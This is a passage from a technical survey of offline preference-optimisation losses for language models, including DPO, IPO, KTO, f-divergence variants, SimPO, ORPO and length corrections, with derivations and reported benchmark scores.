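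The squared loss comes from writing down the optimal policy and regressing on it. For two responses drawn from $\mu$, the regression target is $1/\tau$ if the first wins and 0 if it loses. Each labelled pair counts once in each order, and averaging the two squared errors gives $(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ plus a constant. In the two-response example with a reference that gives both responses equal probability, the winner's probability is now $\sigma(1/\beta)$ with $\beta = 2\tau$, which is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 52% at $\beta = 10$.

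The supporting experiments were tiny and used no language model. Azar and colleagues trained policies over three possible responses for 18,000 steps, with one comparison for each pair of responses and a consistent ranking. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when the penalty was strong.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the fixed target requires the same gap for every labelled pair, which is too large for a nearly tied pair and too small for one with an obvious winner. The fixed target can also leave the ranking wrong. In the running example, the reference model puts the chosen response 3.0 behind the rejected one in log-probability. At $\beta = 1$, IPO reaches zero loss with the chosen response still 2.0 behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024)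 describes this problem in general form.

IPO's optimum also depends on which responses are in the dataset, because it scores a response by how often it beats a draw from $\mu$. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. IPO ranks B above A if C makes up most of the data, but A above B if C is rare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence. DPO's optimum does not have it if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

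### The dataset's penalty and the policy's KL

None of these losses contains a KL term. To find what holds the policy back during training, Tang and colleagues expand the loss around $\Delta = 0$, where training starts:

$$\ell(\beta\Delta) \approx \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\,\beta\Delta + \tfrac12\,\ell''(0)\,\beta^2\Delta^2.$$

The slope $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so the second term widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The third is a penalty on the squared difference of log-ratios, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. (The hinge is straight at zero and has no such term. Its only restraint is that it stops at its target.)

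The KL divergence has a closely related gradient. With $h = \log u$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12 h_\theta(y)^2\big],$$

where the gradient on the right ignores the effect of $\theta$ on the sampling. Both penalties therefore act on squared log-ratios. The difference is that the KL measures them on responses that the policy generates now, and the offline loss measures them on whatever responses the dataset contains.

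That difference can be large. Suppose every pair in the data compares A with B, and the reference model gives a third response, C, 0.1% of the time. A policy that gives C half the time and keeps the ratio of A to B unchanged has $\Delta = 0$ on every pair. Its offline penalty is zero, but its KL is 2.76. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this as an objection to IPO, which controls the ratio between two responses and not the probability of either. The objection applies equally to DPO and the hinge loss, since all three losses depend on the policy only through $\Delta$. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique only when the dataset's distribution covers every response that the reference model can produce.

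The two penalties are both zero at the reference model and roughly agree while the policy stays close to it. They also match better if the dataset's responses resemble the policy's own. Tang and colleagues tracked both quantities while training summarisation models. With a large $\beta$ they rose together, the KL from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared loss from about 0.03 to 3. With a small $\beta$ the squared loss grew quickly and predicted the KL poorly. So the offline penalty is least reliable when the policy moves furthest from the reference, which is when regularisation matters most.

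A more direct remedy is to measure the KL on fresh samples. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), which keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's current responses. They also report the theory behind it, by Song and colleagues, which holds that offline contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO need data that covers every policy the training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best one. The drawback of HyPO is that the model has to generate text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

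### How much the curve matters in practice

The expansion also explains why the same $\beta$ has different effects with different curves. Near the start of training, a curve with strength $\beta$ behaves like the squared curve with strength $\beta\,|\ell''(0)/\ell'(0)|$. The ratio $|\ell''(0)/\ell'(0)|$ is one half for the logistic curve, so DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ to restrain the model equally early in training. Later it needs more than that, because the gradient of the logistic curve never reverses direction.

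Tang and colleagues tested six curves on summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge of true quality. They trained for 20,000 steps at each of several values of $\beta$ and scored checkpoints from each run. For every curve, quality rose and then fell as the KL grew, peaking at about the same height and the same KL. The squared curve and a truncated version of it peaked near $\beta = 1$, while most of the others peaked nearer 10. In a second evaluation, with a PaLM 2 model judging 2,000 summaries, the curves again performed about equally well, and $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of curve.

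A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the Reddit summarisation data, once with the logistic curve and once with the squared curve. Both runs improved at a similar rate at first, but the logistic run peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared run kept its gains. By the end, the average gap $\Delta$ was 73.2 for the logistic curve and 4.7 for the squared one. The logistic curve is almost flat at a gap of 73.2, and the paper's theoretical bound on the policy's error gets worse as the curve flattens.

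Some of that difference comes from $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the logistic run and 0.5 in the squared run. In units of $\beta\Delta$, the gaps were 7.3 and 2.3, respectively. The two studies are easier to reconcile given that Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints, while Agarwal and colleagues followed each run to the end. A team that evaluates often and stops early can probably use either curve, but one that trains for a fixed number of steps has a good reason to prefer the squared one. Both studies used one task and models that are small by current standards.

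### Pessimism about the labels

Another way to give the logistic curve a finite optimum is to assume that the label might be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, first train a pilot DPO model on part of the labelled data. They use a second part to calibrate which preference outcomes the pilot model can rule out, a technique called conformal prediction. The final policy then trains on fresh pairs without labels and maximises its worst-case score over all the rewards that the calibration allows. If calibration leaves only one winner for a pair, the quantity to maximise is

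$$\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\max(m, 0),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that the method still allows for the opposite outcome. For $\varepsilon$ below one half, the best margin gives the favoured response a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is a margin of 2.2, where DPO would have no upper limit. For positive margins the formula is identical to label smoothing, which trains as though a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels were flipped. What the method adds is a way to decide which pairs deserve a preference at all. If calibration cannot rule out either outcome, the best margin is zero.

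The gains so far are small. Liu and colleagues used a ranking version of the method to train Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses. The model picked the better response of a pair 66.6% of the time, against 66.5% for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller at the same target coverage. Liu and colleagues also prove that the method's caution can introduce a bias that adding unlabelled pairs cannot remove while the calibration set and its settings stay fixed.

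### A reference point for unpaired data

Some datasets have no pairs, only responses that users marked as good or bad. DPO fails on these because no second response cancels the intractable term $\beta\log Z(x)$. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh et al., 2024) cancels it against an average instead. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

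Take the policy's own average reward as that point. A response has the implicit reward $\beta h(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the policy's average is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes $Z(x)$. With $z_0$ for the KL, the loss for one response is

$$\lambda_{+}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h(y)-z_0))\big] \;\text{ if good}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h(y)))\big] \;\text{ if bad}.$$

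The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ let the user correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. A good response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the policy's average log-ratio. The curve is a plain sigmoid rather than its logarithm, so the gradient fades at both ends, and a response that the model gets badly wrong has little influence. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, but it also limits what the model learns from hard examples with correct labels.

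KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant in each update, so the KL in the formula only shifts the threshold and is not minimised. In practice, KTO estimates $z_0$ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, instead of sampling from the policy.

### Changing the divergence

Everything so far keeps $\varphi = \log$, which comes from the reverse KL. A broader class, the f-divergences, measures distance as

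$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u(y))\big]$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Replace the KL in the RLHF objective with $D_f$, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero. The result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u(y)) + \lambda(x).$$

The multiplier depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u(y_w)) - \beta f'(u(y_l))\big)$, and the link function is simply $\varphi = f'$. This is f-DPO, from *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023). The derivation needs $f'(u)$ to fall to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. Otherwise the best policy may give some responses exactly zero probability, and the formula for the reward fails there. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints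 the loss without the log-sigmoid and without $\beta$. In that form nothing reduces the push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.)

The earlier example shows what the choice does. The reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B earns one more unit of reward. The last two columns give the optimal policy's probability of B:

| Divergence | Link $\varphi(u)$ | B at β = 1 | B at β = 0.1 |
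|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 32% | 91% |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| χ² plus reverse KL | $u + \log u$ | 15% | 72% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. It has a finite maximum, so it restrains the policy less than the reverse KL at the same $\beta$. $\beta$ needs retuning for each divergence, as it does for each loss curve.

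When $\beta$ is small, reverse KL lets a response's probability fall much further below its reference value than forward KL does. Under forward KL, the multiplier $\lambda$ is at most $\beta$ above the highest reward, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response falls below one eleventh of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, a response's probability can fall by a factor of more than 20,000. During training, DPO needs the two log-ratios to differ by 50 to reach a margin of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Under forward KL, if the chosen response's probability stays where it was, the rejected one only has to fall to about a fiftieth of its reference probability.

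Forward KL should therefore preserve variety but lose some reward. The tests in *Beyond Reverse KL* supported this, as reverse KL typically aligned the model best but reduced the diversity of its output. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), those tests covered film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the latter with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

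Until recently, the theory also favoured reverse KL. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable objective, the known bounds required a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon$ for reverse KL and $1/\epsilon^2$ for forward KL, so halving the error would take twice the data with reverse KL and four times the data with forward KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that forward KL can also reach the $1/\epsilon$ rate, with data that covers only the optimal policy. Its algorithm is also pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, larger for responses with less data, and then optimises the forward-KL objective. When the regularisation is very weak, the rate returns to $1/\epsilon^2$.

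This removes one argument against forward KL but doesn't yet justify f-DPO. The proof assumes numerical rewards for individual responses, but DPO has only preferences between pairs of responses. In addition, f-DPO includes no penalty for scarce data.

### χ² regularisation and partial coverage

The last row of the table is χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which argues that KL is too weak a penalty for learning from a fixed dataset. Suppose the reference model produces some response once in a million samples, and a policy produces it every time. The reverse KL is only 13.8, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. But if the preference data came from the reference model, it contains almost no information about that response.

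The χ²-divergence grows with the ratio itself. With $f(u) = \frac12(u-1)^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left-hand side is a standard measure of how badly data from the reference model covers a policy, and it is one million in this example. Penalising χ² therefore penalises poor coverage directly. On its own, the χ² penalty would break the derivation because $f'(u) = u - 1$ stays finite at zero. Adding the reverse KL fixes this and gives the link $\varphi(u) = u + \log u$, so the only change to DPO's code is to add $u$ to each log-ratio.

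In return, χPO's error relative to any comparison policy provably depends on how well the data covers that policy. The data therefore needs to cover only one good policy, whereas DPO's guarantees require it to cover every policy that DPO might learn. The proof for χPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a model class that contains the regularised optimum, and neither assumption is certain to hold for a real language model.

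A common alternative is to combine the DPO loss with a supervised term on good responses. Earlier proofs gave this combination similar guarantees, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that those proofs require a convex class of reward functions, which neural networks do not form. It constructs a non-convex case in which DPO with the supervised term stays worse than another policy by a fixed amount.

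The extra $u$ can cause numerical problems because it is the probability ratio of a whole response. A log-ratio of 20, which is modest for a few hundred tokens, makes $u$ about 485 million. χPO therefore clips the margin, and a clipped pair contributes no gradient. For a response that has become much less likely, $u$ is close to zero and the link is almost the same as DPO's, so the stronger penalty acts mainly on responses whose probability has risen.

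The loss curve and the link are independent, so a method can change both. *SquareχPO* (2025) keeps the χPO link and replaces the logistic loss with a squared error on the predicted preference probability, to handle noisy labels and labels randomised for privacy.

### Penalising internal representations

All of these divergences compare the probabilities of exact strings. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that this measures behaviour poorly. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else.

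GANPO adds a penalty on the difference between the policy's and the reference model's final-layer hidden states, the vectors from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. These vectors have no explicit probability density, so a KL is impractical to compute. Instead, GANPO trains two small networks, one for chosen and one for rejected responses, to distinguish the policy's hidden states from the reference model's. It trains the policy to make them harder to distinguish while also minimising the ordinary DPO loss, so the new term supplements the token-level regularisation. Because the hidden states come from the dataset's responses, this penalty, like the squared log-ratio, doesn't cover what the policy would generate itself.

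Jiang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Model | Measure | DPO | DPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Win rate | 22.76% | 24.17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length-controlled | 27.79% | 29.69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Win rate | 33.90% | 35.23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Length-controlled | 32.34% | 33.87% |

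The gains were between 1.3 and 1.9 points, and response lengths hardly changed. The advantage grew at high sampling temperatures, which make output more random, because the DPO model lost much more of its ability to follow formatting instructions. But the result depends on the design of the added networks. With a simple multilayer network in place of a transformer, Gemma's length-controlled win rate was 27.52%, slightly below plain DPO's.

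## Deciding whether to keep the reference model and how to treat length

Almost every loss so far compares the policy with a frozen reference model. Some methods update that model during training or change how much it counts for each pair, and others drop it. Dropping it also removes DPO's only correction for response length, so decisions about the reference model and length have to be made together.

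### The reference as an offset

Write $G_\theta$ for the policy's gap on a pair, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, and $G_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model. Then $\Delta = G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}}$, and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta G_\theta - \beta G_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model contributes a single number per pair. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) interprets this number as a target margin that varies from pair to pair. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 3.0, the policy has to favour it by more than that before the pair counts as correctly ranked. If the reference model favours the rejected response, the margin is negative, so the policy can exceed it while still favouring the rejected response, as it does in the running example.

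In that example, the policy's gap is −1.4 and the reference's is −3.0. At $\beta = 1$, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.168. Without the reference offset, the weight would be 0.802, nearly five times as large. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two weights are 0.460 and 0.535, so the offset hardly matters for a gap of this size.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this early loss of gradient "premature satisfaction". They measured $G_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback with three reference models based on Llama 3 8B. Even the strongest favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

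The offset from the reference model is a problem only if the designer wants the chosen response to end up more likely than the rejected one. The optimal policy can favour a rejected response, because the KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's preferences.

### Clipping the offset

Yuan and colleagues do want that, and they ignore the reference whenever it favours the rejected response:

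$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta G_\theta - \beta\max(0, G_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, an abbreviation it shares with the unrelated method that adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO.

The result is no longer DPO with a different reference model, because the offset depends on which response won. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and the reference puts A 3.0 behind B. DPO keeps that gap because the labels favour neither response. Under the clipped loss, the offset is zero for pairs A won and 3.0 for pairs B won, so the loss is lowest when A is only 1.5 behind. The clipped loss therefore moves the policy towards responses the reference ranks lower, even when the labels provide no evidence for them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the loss may amplify wrong labels when the reference ranked the responses correctly.

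With the same starting checkpoint and settings, the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and 60.4% after Hybrid-DPO. The Hybrid-DPO model also won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's headline scores also rely on a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra fixed target of 10 for the gap. With both changes, the average AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 3 8B was 8.9 points above DPO's. Without them, the advantage was 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

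### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep the DPO loss and let the reference model follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO (trust region DPO), has two versions. The hard version copies the policy's parameters into the reference every $\tau$ steps. The soft version mixes them in at every step, with a mixing weight $\omega$:

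$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \omega\,\theta + (1-\omega)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

A hard update resets $\Delta$ to zero on every pair, so each pair's weight returns to one half, its value at the start of training. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this helps because DPO's loss surface flattens as margins grow. A flat surface makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen responses once it has started.

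The reset also changes what $\beta$ means. If training reached the optimum between resets, each stage would multiply the previous policy by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and $k$ stages would end at the optimal policy for $\beta/k$. With $\tau = 32$ and a batch of 128 pairs, one pass through UltraFeedback contains about 15 stages. Real stages stop well short of the optimum, but the distance from the original model still depends on the number of resets as well as on $\beta$.

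In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, TR-DPO gave better responses than DPO at the same large KL, and its quality peaked further from the starting model. A team that uses TR-DPO should therefore measure KL against the original checkpoint, because the KL from the current reference will look small throughout. The team also cannot compute the reference's log-probabilities once in advance, since the reference changes during training.

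### Adapting β to the batch or the pair

Since the offset is $\beta G_{\text{ref}}$, changing $\beta$ from pair to pair also changes how much weight the reference model gets. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested different values of $\beta$ on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. When the two responses were close in quality, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. A larger $\beta$ helped when they replaced the rejected responses with text from a small fine-tuned model, which made the two responses easy to tell apart.

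Their method therefore raises $\beta$ for batches with large margins:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + k(\bar M - M_0)\big].$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average of $\beta_0\Delta$, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $k$ lies between 0 and 1. The method also filters out pairs whose margins are far from the average. Wu and colleagues report that using a separate $\beta$ for each pair made training unstable.

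Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do set it pair by pair. Their ε-DPO asks how $G_\theta$ would change if the model had trained with a slightly different $\beta$. Retraining would be far too expensive, but the formula for the optimal policy offers a shortcut: dividing $\beta$ by $1+\varepsilon$ multiplies every log-ratio by $1+\varepsilon$, apart from a normalising term. Applied token by token to the logits $f$, the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities, this gives the approximations

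$$\frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}:\;(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}:\;(1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}.$$

A pair uses the smaller $\beta$ if the gap grows steadily as $\beta$ falls, and the larger $\beta$ if the gap grows steadily as $\beta$ rises. Otherwise, $\beta$ stays the same. The average $\beta$ across the batch then becomes the starting value for the next step.

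β-DPO raises $\beta$ when margins are large, while Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which ε-DPO raises it have smaller margins on average. The rules conflict because Wu and colleagues treat a larger $\beta$ as caution, whereas Lee and colleagues treat it as a stronger gradient on confusing pairs. DPO's gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which increases with $\beta$ while $\beta\Delta$ is below about 1.28 and decreases above that. A larger $\beta$ therefore strengthens the gradient for most pairs early in training.

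Neither rule corresponds to a single KL-regularised objective. The derivation allows $\beta$ to vary with the prompt, but under these rules the same response can have a different $\beta$ in each pair.

These are the published scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on responses it generated itself. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical problems, also judged by GPT-4:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
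|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | Not reported |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. TR-DPO gained about 9 points in raw win rate but only about 3 after the length adjustment, which suggests its models wrote longer answers. In a separate comparison with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO moved further from the starting model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and could not match ε-DPO's quality at the same KL.

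ε-DPO adds little overhead if the reference model is already in memory. Precomputing the reference model's outputs takes a lot of storage, because ε-DPO uses logits for the whole vocabulary at every token, not just one log-probability per response. For UltraFeedback, with 500-token responses, Llama 3's vocabulary and two bytes per number, these logits would take up roughly 16 terabytes.

### Dropping the reference

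Three well-known losses use no reference model. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the policy's average log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected responses, and let $p = e^{a}$, which is a typical token probability. The losses for one pair are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CPO:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\beta G_\theta) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\\
\text{ORPO:}\quad & -\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\tfrac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\tfrac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big) - a_w\\
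\text{SimPO:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \kappa)
\end{aligned}$$

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) sets DPO's offset to zero and adds a supervised term on the chosen response. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has a supervised term, but it compares odds instead of probabilities. It is meant to replace separate supervised fine-tuning, and *ORPO* (2024) argues that a probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too harshly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. If the chosen response has a typical token probability of 0.5, the rejected response's must fall to 0.07 to reach a margin of 2 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.12 with an odds ratio.

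SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no supervised term. It replaces the offset with a constant target $\kappa$, which Meng and colleagues call γ. They chose the average log-probability as the reward because it is close to what a model maximises when it generates text. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

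Deleting the reference model changes the objective. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the margin $\beta G_\theta$ by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The partition function cancels as before. An entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all responses, so the regulariser pulls the policy towards random text and the optimum does not depend on the starting model. SimPO's averaging and target do not come from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as empirical additions.

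### What limits drift without a reference

In CPO and ORPO, the supervised term keeps the probability of the chosen responses high. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes ORPO's term as a form of regularisation. Because the supervised term averages over the dataset, it works like a forward KL towards the distribution that produced the chosen responses. That distribution is close to the starting model only if the starting model wrote those responses.

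SimPO has nothing comparable. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the natural resistance of large models to forgetting. They found that the KL from the starting model stayed reasonably small, but they measured it on held-out chosen responses, which says little about what the policy would generate itself. Their later experiments show how much depends on the learning rate. All of these runs started from Llama 3 8B Instruct:

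| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The checkpoint trained at the highest learning rate had the best chat score but lost 21 points on mathematics. Anyone who looked only at the chat benchmark would have picked it, and the researchers did release it. Gemma 2 9B showed no such loss at similar rates, so the safe range has to be found for each model.

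A reference model does not reliably prevent this kind of forgetting either. In the original comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which used a different GSM8K set-up, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO. It stayed much higher with the losses that include a supervised term, at 67.4% for CPO and 64.6% for ORPO. Adding a supervised term to a later version of SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%. The pattern did not appear on Mistral 7B Instruct, where DPO preserved the model's mathematics score and CPO and ORPO lowered it slightly.

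The fixed dataset also seems to matter. Çağatan and Akgün tried the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own samples. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, every entropy setting ended in over-optimisation and failed to beat the starting model, even at low learning rates. The usual KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. When the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its responses less likely. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained more stably, and each configuration ran only once, so the effect of size is unclear. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a reference-free loss in online training without some other restraint.

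Saving time and memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model. SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation, but DPO can get much of the same saving by precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities.

### Why length enters the margin

DPO's log-ratio sums one term per token. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, in good and bad responses alike. A 200-token response then has a log-ratio of 4 and a 100-token response has 2. If the longer response is the chosen one, $\Delta$ is 2, even though the model has learned nothing about quality. Long responses also contribute more terms to the gradient. When the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the loss can fall simply because the model has learned to favour longer responses.

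The problem is far larger without a reference. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the same two responses have log-probabilities of −100 and −50 before training, so $G_\theta$ starts at −50. DPO's offset cancels this exactly at the start. CPO has no offset, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its margin starts at −5 and training strongly increases the long response's probability.

Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the averaging from SimPO. On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, the average response length on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 1,868 to 2,345, and the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. So DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length.

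Clipping the offset can also remove a useful correction for length, because a negative $G_{\text{ref}}$ may mean only that the chosen response is longer, rather than that the reference model prefers the rejected response. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO by 16.5 points on raw win rate but by only 3.8 on length-adjusted win rate, as one would expect if Hybrid-DPO's answers had become longer. The other three main settings did not show this pattern.

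### Correcting for length

Let the chosen and rejected responses have $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, and let $n$ be the smaller of the two. Each method below puts a different margin inside DPO's $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised DPO | $\beta\big(\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_t h^w_t - \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_t h^l_t\big)$ |
| R-DPO (length-regularised) | $\beta\Delta + \alpha(n_w - n_l)$ |
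| SamPO (down-sampled) | $\beta\big(\sum_{t\in S_w} h^w_t - \sum_{t\in S_l} h^l_t\big)$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of $n$ tokens |
| LD-DPO (length-desensitised) | $\beta\big(\sum_t c_t h^w_t - \sum_t c_t h^l_t\big)$, where $c_t = 1$ for the first $n$ tokens and $\rho$ after that |

In the example where every token gains 0.02, averaging and SamPO both reduce the spurious gap from 2 to zero. LD-DPO reduces it to $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 1$, LD-DPO is ordinary DPO, and at $\rho = 0$ it ignores all tokens beyond the length of the shorter response.

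SamPO's expected margin is $n$ times the length-normalised one, so SamPO removes the same bias as averaging but still gives longer pairs larger margins. It also adds sampling noise, and its sample may miss a decisive token in the longer response. LD-DPO involves no randomness, but it assumes that the end of the longer response matters less, which is a bad assumption for mathematics because the answer comes last.

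Averaging over tokens changes the scale of $\beta$. SimPO usually uses values of 2 to 2.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, but on a 250-token response a $\beta$ of 2.5 puts a weight of only 0.01 on each token. Switching on length normalisation while leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 will shrink the gradient by a factor of several hundred. Losses for multi-turn tasks can normalise over turns instead.

R-DPO is the only one of the four that keeps the exact KL interpretation. To derive it, subtract $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The optimal policy then satisfies

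$$r(x,y) = \beta h^*(y) + \alpha\,n(y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $n(y)$ is the length of the response, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the margin in the table. The penalty changes the reward and leaves the token weights alone. In the other three methods, a token's weight depends on the final length of its own response or of the other one, so the value terms no longer cancel and the loss has no exact KL interpretation.

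R-DPO's coefficient $\alpha$ needs care, however. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1. If lengths are in tokens, even 0.05 adds 5 to the margin when the chosen response is 100 tokens longer. That pair starts with a weight of 0.007, while a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.993. The loss therefore nearly discards every pair in which the longer response was chosen.

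### Scores and response lengths

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral 7B, win rate | Length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 914 | 26.0% | 1,920 |
| DPO | 15.1% | 1,477 | 40.3% | 1,883 |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 1,335 | 41.1% | 1,854 |
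| CPO | 9.8% | 1,827 | 28.9% | 2,166 |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 1,475 | 28.5% | 1,888 |
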